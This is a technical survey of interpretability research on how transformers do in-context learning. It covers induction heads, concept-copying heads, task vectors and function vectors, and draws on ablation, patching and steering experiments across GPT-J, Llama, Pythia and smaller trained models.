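A perfect induction head scores 1. On a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.011. Godey and Artzi count heads that score above 0.3 as induction heads, but any cut-off is a convention because the scores vary continuously.

Olsson and colleagues compute their version of the score on 25 random tokens repeated four times. The score measures only attention, so a head can score highly without copying anything. They therefore also require a head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. Some of their larger models contained a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit.

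### The original case, 2021–2022

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in 2021 by analysing the weights of two-layer transformers without MLPs. A year later, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, through training. They proposed that induction heads, including looser versions, might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, not by few-shot accuracy.

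In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the difference in loss between tokens early and late in the text rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high late in the text as early on. The training loss also fell unusually fast during this period, leaving a visible bump in its curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

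Predictions for individual tokens changed as expected from copying. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two developments that coincide may share a cause without one producing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a blend of the current token's key and the previous token's,

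$$k'_s = \beta\, k_s + (1-\beta)\, k_{s-1},$$

with a trainable $\beta$ between 0 and 1 for each head. This makes the previous-token head unnecessary, so a single layer is enough for induction. As predicted, one-layer models now showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

Finally, they ablated heads one at a time in the small models. In those without MLPs, almost the entire token-loss difference came from induction heads. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, where the effects of different heads no longer simply add up. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, because the number of heads and the cost of each run both grow with model size. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

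| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses only 14 or 15 snapshots from all of training for the large models, so even the match in timing between induction heads forming and in-context learning improving is less precise there. The paper also raises the possibility that models learn at this point in training to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that contribute just as much. Its broad claim about large models was therefore an extrapolation, and Yin and Steinhardt have since argued that other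 heads matter more for few-shot accuracy.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

Later work has explained much of the abruptness. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) held some activations fixed throughout training and identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. This makes sense because finding the right position is of little use until the head can copy from it, and vice versa. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. Changes along only three directions in the space of weights explained how the induction head emerged, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the context length.

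The training data also affect when induction heads form. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models (a family of open models with public training data) of 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX source and XML, a markup format with many recurring tags. Chen and colleagues then retrained the models with these samples, at most a tenth of the data, either removed or repeated. Removing them delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating random samples had no comparable effect. In-context learning changed along with the heads.

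Chen and colleagues regard this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is certainly better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but repetitive text could also train other components that use context, so the experiment doesn't isolate the heads as cleanly as ablation does. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all versions, so they don't depend on a few special documents.

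### Recent ablations and a built-in copying module

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small open models and found an induction head in each, with top scores between 0.87 and 0.98. To measure the top head's effect on a synthetic copying task, Saldaña Ulloa set its output to zero and compared the result with doing the same to 24 randomly chosen heads. Zeroing the top head harmed copying significantly more than zeroing random heads in OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but the difference was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Since a model can have more than one induction head, others may have compensated.

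Removing the MLP of the same layer reduced copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70m, the copying measure fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP is much larger than a single head, and setting its entire output to zero disturbs everything that later layers receive, so this drop doesn't show that the MLP does the copying. A large drop after an ablation is not enough to identify the copying component, but for the heads there is also independent evidence from their attention and weights.

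Another control supports a role for the head that is specific to copying. Saldaña Ulloa measured how much worse Pythia-160m predicted impossible letter strings than real words. Ablating the top induction head clearly impaired copying but barely changed this gap, which went from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte.

If induction heads form because language rewards copying, a model that can copy by other means should need fewer of them. Godey and Artzi provide something close to a test of this. They gave models of up to 1.7 billion parameters a module that compares the final hidden state with those at earlier positions and assigns each position a weight $\alpha_s$. The probability of a token $v$ is then

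$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{vocab}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{s:\, x_s = v} \alpha_s ,$$

where $p_{\text{vocab}}$ is the usual prediction over the whole vocabulary and $\lambda$, which the model computes anew for each token, controls how much to copy. The training data contained no labels telling the model when to copy.

On random sequences of 128 tokens in which half the tokens were repeats, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the module had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. But the models with the module that used full or mixed attention copied better, and they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly. A high induction score on short sequences therefore does not guarantee reliable copying over long distances.

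Different parts of a network appear able to take over copying. The module also improved predictions of tokens that the model didn't copy, so its benefits don't measure how much language modelling depends on copying. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the improvement to a side effect of the module, which gives the training signal a less compressed path back into the network. When they blocked that path, most of the improvement disappeared.

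### Matching by similarity

The circuit can also match tokens that are related but not identical, because a different matrix $M$ can give them a high score $x_t^{\top} M x_{s-1}$. If earlier layers have already processed the text, the head can match richer features than token identity. Olsson and colleagues write this looser pattern as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B.

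Olsson and colleagues tested one head in their 13-billion-parameter model on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number encodes one of four combinations: a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the labels of earlier lines with the same combination, even when none of the words matched. The head also met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens. A head like this can solve a classification task from demonstrations if the correct label already appears in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues present the example as an anecdote and did not ablate the head to check whether the model relied on it.

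Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained transformers on sequences of random vectors with no exact matches. The last vector in each sequence is a transformed, noisy version of an earlier one, and the model has to output the vector that followed the earlier one, also transformed and with noise. The vectors are new every time, so the model cannot memorise pairs. Transformers still developed a previous-token head and an induction head, and the loss fell sharply as the two formed. Gonon and colleagues then froze the attention blocks and retrained only the input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The model quickly learned the new task, which suggests that the circuit performs a general match-and-copy operation.

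### Copying meanings instead of tokens

Token-by-token copying works poorly when a word and its counterpart have different numbers of tokens, as with the French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found what they call concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

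To find these heads, they used words that the models split into several tokens, such as "w|ax|wing". A prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and "w". In a corrupted version, the first half consisted of different random tokens, leaving nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues patched one head's output from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the final "w". They then measured the probability of "ax", the token after the one that comes next:

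$$\text{concept score} = \text{average over words of } \big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\big],$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the word. If the head had carried only the next token, "w", it should have done little for "ax". When the researchers replaced the words with arbitrary strings of tokens, the largest effects were at least three times smaller. This suggests that the heads transport meaningful units, not just several tokens at once.

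Token-copying heads and concept heads also differ in where they attend. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", token-copying heads attend to its first token, while concept heads attend to its last, where models tend to represent the meaning of the whole word. Only a few heads do both.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group on prompts with a list of ten words followed by a second list, which repeated the first or gave translations, synonyms or antonyms, depending on the task. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the token-copying heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left the other tasks largely intact. Ablating the concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect nonsense copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since it can copy them by either route. The split was less clear in Pythia-6.9b,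 and weaker for single-token words.

When its 32 strongest token-copying heads were ablated, Llama 2 7B began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly, for example turning "in many cases" into "many times". After the same ablation, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The concept heads' outputs don't seem tied to a language. When Feucht and colleagues took these outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama 2 7B produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. The model therefore carries the meaning and the task at least partly through different heads, although the head with the highest concept score in each Llama model was also the top function-vector head.

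### Why copying cannot produce "light"

In the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", the current token is the last arrow, and "cold" and "down" each come right after an earlier arrow. With the same scores as before and a start marker in front, an exact-matching induction head puts about 48.5% of its attention on each of these two words and almost none on anything else, so it raises the logits of two wrong answers. A head that matches on two preceding tokens has nothing to copy, because "dark →" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt.

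Matching by similarity may help the model predict the arrow after "dark", because arrows also followed "hot" and "up". But at the final arrow, the head can still only copy tokens from the prompt, and no mixture of "cold" and "down" gives the opposite of "dark". Better matching can't fix this because the limitation is in the head's value path.

A concept head can go further and copy the meaning of "dark" to the final arrow, but this alone would favour "dark" or a synonym. Another component must supply the relation "opposite", and the model must apply it to the copied meaning. This fits the ablations by Feucht and colleagues, in which antonyms depended on concept heads, because the model cannot reverse a meaning that never reaches the place where it computes the answer. The idea of copying can also include heads that copy an operation, but these heads carry the task, and later layers produce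 the answer.

### Copying without an error signal

Copying can give the same answer as an optimizer. In the sequence A B A B A C A, the tokens right after each earlier A are B, B and C. An exact-matching induction head divides its attention equally among them, so B receives two thirds of the weight and C one third. This mixture also minimizes the average squared error over the three examples, so gradient descent on that average would converge to it. The prediction alone therefore doesn't show which procedure the model used.

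The keys and values stored in an induction circuit arguably pass the first test for implicit optimization, because together they define a rule from the current token to the next. The circuit fails the other two tests because it never subtracts a predicted token from the one that actually followed, so it has no error to correct the rule with. When the pattern A B repeats, the second B counts as much as the first, even though the first had already made it predictable.

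An error-driven learner can predict a different token from the same examples. Suppose it processes them one by one and moves its weights halfway towards each observed token. The first B raises the weight on B from 0 to 0.5, and the second raises it only to 0.75 because the remaining error has halved. After C, the weights are 0.375 for B and 0.5 for C, so the learner predicts C, whereas the induction head still predicts B.

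Copying is harder to distinguish from optimization when heads match by similarity, because their similarity-weighted average closely resembles the result of a single gradient step from zero. A trained layer that behaves like one such step could therefore be an induction-like copier. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of an internal optimizer in their models, but they designed their experiments to detect copying and could have missed an error signal elsewhere in the network.

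## What shows that a prompt's examples are compressed into one task vector?

In the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", the model can copy "dark" to the final arrow, but it also needs the relation "opposite" there. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) argue in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that one vector, the hidden state at the final arrow in a middle layer, encodes this relation. They took the name "task vector" from work on differences between model weights, but their vectors consist of activations.

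On this view the forward pass has two parts. The first, $\mathcal{A}$, turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta(S)$ without using the query $x$. The second, $f$, works out the answer from $x$ and $\theta$ without going back to $S$. If $T([S,x])$ is the model's output for the whole prompt, the claim is

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S)).$$

The architecture does not guarantee that the examples are compressed into one vector. Attention heads at the final arrow can attend to the demonstrations and the query in every layer, so the model could instead compare the query "dark" with "hot" and "up" one at a time, as a nearest-neighbour classifier would. It would then need the examples themselves, not just a summary of the task, to answer the query.

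### Moving the vector to a new prompt

An ordinary run can't test the formula because the hidden state at the final arrow already depends on the query, and the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations.

Hendel and colleagues solve the first problem with a dummy query. For antonyms, they would run "hot → cold, up → down, big →" and save the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer $L$. This state is $\theta$, and it can't contain anything about the actual query, "dark". They also tried blocking attention to the query instead, but that worked poorly. For the second problem, they patch $\theta$ into the zero-shot prompt "dark →", at the arrow after layer $L$. The later layers can still attend to the position of "dark", but $\theta$ is their only source of information about the demonstrations.

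Overwriting the arrow's hidden state also deletes any information about "dark" that it held by layer $L$. So $L$ must be late enough that the layers below it have already identified the task, but early enough that the layers above it can retrieve the query again and apply the task. This is probably why the choice of layer matters so much. Hendel and colleagues tested different layers on a separate development set, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models.

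They tested 18 tasks: six on letters or lists of letters, four translation tasks, four linguistic tasks such as plurals and antonyms, and four that require facts such as capital cities. The seven models, from the LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-J families, had between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. Patching in the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations. Without either, the models answered only 10 to 20% of queries correctly.

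For LLaMA 13B, the averages over the 18 tasks are 87% with demonstrations, 79% with the vector and 15% with neither. Individual tasks vary a good deal:

| Task (LLaMA 13B) | Neither | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Last letter of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
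| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

The smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, was much worse at translating from English to Spanish with the vector than with demonstrations, scoring 26% compared with 76%. Sometimes the vector did better than the demonstrations it came from. Pythia 12B named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 96% of the time with the vector and 76% with demonstrations.

The result carries over to newer models, though with larger losses in accuracy. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-8B scored zero on both translation and uppercasing. The vector raised these scores to 49% and 95%, compared with 69% and 100% for eight demonstrations. It recovered very little accuracy on tasks such as reversing a list.

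Accuracy is also a loose test of an equation. If a model is right on 87% of queries with demonstrations and on 79% with the vector, the two sets of correct answers might share as little as 66% of the queries. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, therefore compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible label. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

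$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{demonstrations}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Across four classification datasets and two models, lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable stand-in for divergence, but a vector can produce the right answers without reproducing the confidence the model would have had.

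### Demonstrations for one task, vector for another

The later layers had no demonstrations to use in the zero-shot prompt, but in a normal run they do, and they might use them. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of task A and patched in a vector for task B, where both tasks take the same kind of input. For instance, if the prompt is "a → b, c → d, f →" and the vector is for uppercase, the correct output is "g" for the demonstrated task and "F" for the vector's task.

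| Task A (demonstrations) | Task B (vector) | Accuracy on A, no patch | Accuracy on B, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last in list | First in list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly performs task B, the vector's task, even though the prompt's examples show task A. This is better evidence that the later layers take the task from the final arrow than the zero-shot result is, because here they could also have taken it from the examples. But the patch also erased the information about task A already stored at the arrow, so the later layers had a finished summary of B and only the raw examples of A. The table gives accuracy on task B only, and some of the remaining errors in the first two task pairs could be correct answers to task A.

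### What the vectors contain

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should stay much the same when the examples change. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task with LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Each task's vectors formed their own cluster on a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. The distances between the original vectors were also smaller within tasks than between them, which is useful evidence because t-SNE can exaggerate gaps. Differences in the input can't explain all of this, since "next letter" and "to uppercase" formed separate clusters even though both take single lowercase letters.

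The task vector $\theta$ can also be decoded into words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the last hidden state. In LLaMA 13B, the top tokens for French-to-English translation included "English" and, slightly lower, "translate". For the task of giving the previous letter of the alphabet, they included "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words appeared in the prompts.

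The lists are much less tidy than these examples suggest. "English" shares the top ten with "Mason" and "Santi", and the lists for Pythia 12B consist largely of single letters and words like "in" and "the". For turning verbs into gerunds, GPT-J's vector gave "getting", "storing", "working" and other gerunds, which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task. A vector could help a lot merely by favouring the right kind of answer. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) argue that effective task vectors for classification mostly work this way, by restoring the model's recognition of the possible labels.

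### What Hendel and colleagues leave open

Hendel and colleagues concede that their tasks are simple and that every answer is a single token. More complex tasks may need more than one vector. They also don't explain how the model forms the vector or how it uses it.

Later work has made some progress on how the vector forms and how the model uses it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that later layers act on an added vector mainly through the value and output matrices of attention heads. Their overall effect is close to linear, despite the nonlinear steps in between. They rotate a vector added at an early layer towards the directions of task-related words, and mostly stretch one added at a late layer.

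They also trained vectors by gradient descent on the correct answers instead of extracting them from a prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over seven datasets, the trained vectors beat the extracted ones at every layer and matched or exceeded ordinary in-context learning when added at early layers. One vector can therefore hold all the information these tasks require, and the losses in the original experiment come from the extraction. The trained vectors also show that a vector can trigger a task even if the model never computed it from demonstrations.

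### When small transformers form task vectors

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find out when task vectors form. In their main task, each prompt has its own linear function $y = w \cdot x$ with six weights. They saved a hidden state from a prompt with examples and patched it into a prompt with only a new input. With the patched state, a three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for predictions that use no information about the function. So ordinary training can produce task vectors.

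However, the vectors appeared only when inputs and outputs alternated directly. When the researchers put an arrow-like token between each input and its output, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, they found no vector. They suspect that language models summarise the task at the arrow because they have learned its meaning from text, whereas in a small model the arrow is only an extra position.

Model size also affected how clearly the task vector formed, and the effect of width depended on the task. For linear functions, deeper models spread the information about the function over several layers, and wider hidden states made the vector less distinct. Yang, Lin and colleagues think these larger models have enough capacity to approximate the least-squares answer directly, so they don't need to store the task in a vector first. For another task, $y = (ax + b) \bmod 1000$ with only nine possible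 combinations of $a$ and $b$, wider hidden states made the vector clearer. Restricting attention to the last few tokens also helped the vector form, but made in-context learning slightly worse.

Even the error of 0.25 depended on 50 demonstration prompts for each function. With one prompt, the patched model did no better than chance. A model doing in-context learning has only one prompt, so here it must have relied on more than the vector the researchers could extract.

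They then changed the training to encourage task vectors. Besides the usual loss on the next output, the model pays a second loss for predicting the output of a separate input from a patched hidden state $\tau$ alone:

$$\ell\big(M(P_i),\, y_{i+1}\big) + \ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}};\, \tau),\, y_{\text{test}}\big).$$

Here $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ examples and a new input, and $\tau$ comes from a layer chosen in advance. In eight-layer models with ordinary training, patching gave almost random predictions. With the extra loss, patching came close to normal in-context learning if the chosen layer was in the middle or later. Models trained with this loss also performed better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. But the ordinary eight-layer models also learned the tasks in context, without a vector that could be transferred between prompts. In-context learning evidently doesn't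 require compressing the examples into one place, even if large language models often compress examples this way.

### Selecting a known task or fitting a new one

Hendel and colleagues call $\mathcal{A}$ a "learning algorithm", a term from learning theory, where such an algorithm searches for the function that best fits its data. Their experiment doesn't show that $\mathcal{A}$ searches for anything. It might choose the most likely task $k$ from those the model already knows and output the matching vector, or it might find the parameters with the smallest error on the demonstrations:

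$$\mathcal{A}(S) = \theta_{\hat k},\quad \hat k = \arg\max_k P(k \mid S) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{A}(S) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

Both depend only on $S$, so they satisfy the formula. They also predict the clusters, since different examples of the same task should lead to the same choice or to nearly the same best fit. Both are also compatible with the conflict test.

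Selection is a simpler explanation than fitting for the results on the 18 tasks. For capitals, translations and antonyms, the answer to a new query has to come from the weights, because the examples don't contain it. A test for fitting would need tasks that can't have appeared in the model's training data.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish the two as task recognition and task learning. On 16 classification datasets, they gave GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models demonstrations with random labels, which can only help a model recognise the task. Accuracy was above chance but hardly rose with larger models or more examples. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that the model had to learn a new mapping, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. Large models therefore do more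 than recognise a task from its inputs and labels. But Pan and colleagues concede that a model might be matching the new pattern to a concept it learned in training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. They also didn't look inside the models, so their results don't show that the new mapping is stored in a task vector. On made-up rules such as "1 if the string is longer than five letters", *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports 78% accuracy with demonstrations but only 57% with a single vector taken from a prompt that contains them.

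Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, look for both abilities within one vector. Their recognition part raises the scores of all the possible labels together, and their learning part raises one label's score relative to the others. Changing the strength of the two parts often improved accuracy. However, the intervention adds the same vector for every query, so the learning part can correct a bias towards "negative", but distinguishing positive film reviews from negative ones still depends on the rest of the network.

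Small transformers offer cleaner cases because researchers know exactly which tasks were in the training data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a fixed set of Markov chains (random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before) and found a vector that identifies the chain. Patching in the vector for another chain made the model predict by that chain's rules, so the vector selects among chains the model learned in training.

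The results of Yang, Lin and colleagues on linear functions suggest the opposite. The functions' weights cluster around six centres, so a vector might only encode which cluster a function belongs to. The reported chance level of 1.2 is consistent with a standard deviation of 1/4 for each weight around its centre. A prediction based only on the cluster would then have an error of $6 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.375$. The measured error of 0.25 is lower, which suggests that the vector also encoded information about the particular function, which the model can only have got from the examples.

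A network can also combine a task vector with regression. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 inputs, of which only four affect the output. The relevant inputs were always one of four possible groups, and their weights were new in every prompt. Early in training, the model's errors looked like those of a regression on all 16 inputs. As its hidden states separated into four clusters, one for each group, it switched to regression on the four relevant inputs. Patching in the average hidden state for the correct group reduced the error, while patching in the average for a wrong group increased it sharply. Because this average comes from many prompts with different weights, it can encode which inputs matter but not their weights, which the model still had to work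 out from the examples in the prompt.

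## How are function vectors found, and what do they carry?

A hidden state copied from another prompt contains everything the network has written at that position, including traces of the prompt's format and of the dummy query. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the part that carries the task. Their first experiment was similar to one that Hendel and colleagues ran at around the same time. They averaged the hidden states at the final position of many antonym prompts, after layer 12 of GPT-J. When they added this average to zero-shot prompts, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they turned to individual attention heads, since only attention can move information from the demonstrations to the final position.

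### Ranking heads by what they restore

Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on 100 correct prompts for a task, each with ten demonstrations, and average every head's output at the final position.
2. Run it on 25 shuffled-label prompts for the same task and record the probability of the right answer.
3. Run each shuffled prompt again, overwriting one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability rises.
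4. Average the rise for each head over all prompts and tasks, and rank the heads by it.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the top-ranked heads.

Let $a_j(p)$ be the output of head $j$ on prompt $p$, and $P_t$ the set of correct prompts for task $t$. The average from step 1 is

$$\bar a_j^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_j(p).$$

The rise in step 3 is the head's causal indirect effect on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with right answer $y$:

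$$\mathrm{CIE}_j(\tilde p) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_j := \bar a_j^{\,t}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big).$$

Its mean over prompts and tasks is the average indirect effect. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top-ranked heads, the function vector for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_j^{\,t}.$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, and only the averages change.

This invented example has three heads, one task and hidden states of three numbers. Without a patch, the right answer has a probability of 0.10 on the first shuffled prompt and 0.20 on the second.

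| Head | Probability on prompt 1 after patch | Probability on prompt 2 after patch | Average indirect effect | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.05 | (2, 0, 1) |
| B | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.02 | (0, 1, 1) |
| C | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.025 | (1, −2, 0) |

With two heads in $\mathcal{A}$, the function vector is (2, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 2). Adding it to a zero-shot prompt's final hidden state, (1, 4, 0), gives (3, 5, 2), which the remaining layers then process.

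Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, adding more than about ten heads helped little on most tasks. No single head restores a task, and the largest average indirect effect was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. At the final position, the selected heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "cold" and "down". Induction heads attend similarly, but only three of GPT-J's ten selected heads also scored fairly high on repeated random tokens, between 0.31 and 0.56.

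Averaging over 100 prompts keeps what the prompts have in common and removes most of what is specific to one set of examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead computes a vector for each prompt, which lets researchers study how that prompt's demonstrations combine.

### How much of the task comes back

In their main tests, Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through the network, at layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in Llama 2 70B. Their six tasks were antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

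| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels + vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of that accuracy the vector recovers. Including the other queries changed the results very little. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The higher scores on shuffled prompts make sense because these prompts already show the format and the kind of answer, so the vector only has to supply the relation.

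The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Even when the sentence called for a synonym, the vector raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. For example, the model gave "correct" as a synonym for "erroneous". With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued in French, so the vector evidently captured more than a mapping between single words.

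The method depends on some heads having a large effect. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found that function vectors in Llama 2-Chat 7B worked well for capitals and other word mappings but poorly for rewriting toxic sentences. When the task was to continue a negative sentence in a positive tone, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. Performance across tasks closely followed the combined indirect effect of the 20 strongest heads.

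### Does the vector trigger a computation or just favour certain words?

Todd and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that a function vector for capitals does more than raise the score of every capital city and leave the model to pick the one that best fits the query.

The effect of a function vector depends on the layer where it is added. The effect is strongest in early and middle layers, drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the network, and is nearly zero in the last layers. This drop suggests that later layers have to act on the vector to produce the answer. If the vector directly raised the logits of the right words, it should work at least as well near the end, because anything added to the residual stream stays there until a later layer counteracts it. Scale might explain part of the drop, since hidden states often grow longer with depth and a vector of fixed length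 then has less effect.

Antonyms also rule out a simple form of word arithmetic, in which adding a constant offset $v$ to the embedding of "big" gives the embedding of "small". The same offset would have to lead back again:

$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \qquad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 0.$$

One function vector makes GPT-J respond to either word in a pair of opposites with the other. Another makes it name the next item in a series, including Monday after Sunday and "a" after "z". Each vector is the same for every query, so the rest of the network must compute the part of the answer that depends on the query.

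Todd and colleagues then looked at the words a vector favours, by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix as Hendel and colleagues did. The top words for plurals were plural nouns such as "cards" and "helmets", and for capitals they were capital cities. For antonyms they included "negate" and "counterpart", while the French vector gave mostly nonsense. To test whether these words account for the effect, the researchers used optimisation to build new vectors that decode to nearly the same probabilities, either for the top 100 tokens or for all 50,000 or so. They then compared zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J:

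| Task | Function vector | Matched on top 100 tokens | Matched on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words alone recover a good part of the original vector's performance for capitals, but almost none for antonyms and French. The success in the last column doesn't show that the vector works by favouring words. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so an exact match on 50,000 probabilities would nearly determine the vector's direction, and the new vector would be close to the original by construction.

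A further test measured which words became more likely when the capitals vector was added. For the query South Africa, "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", became about 110 times as likely as before. "London" became less than four times as likely, although it was among the words the vector itself favoured most. For Syria, the largest rise was for "Damascus". So the model combines the vector with the query before producing an answer.

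This second step can fail in a very small model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) extracted a similar vector from GPT-2 small, subtracting what each head would contribute on average in ordinary text. With the capitals vector, the model named a capital city for all 120 test queries but almost never the right one. So a vector can determine the category of the answer without triggering a correct lookup.

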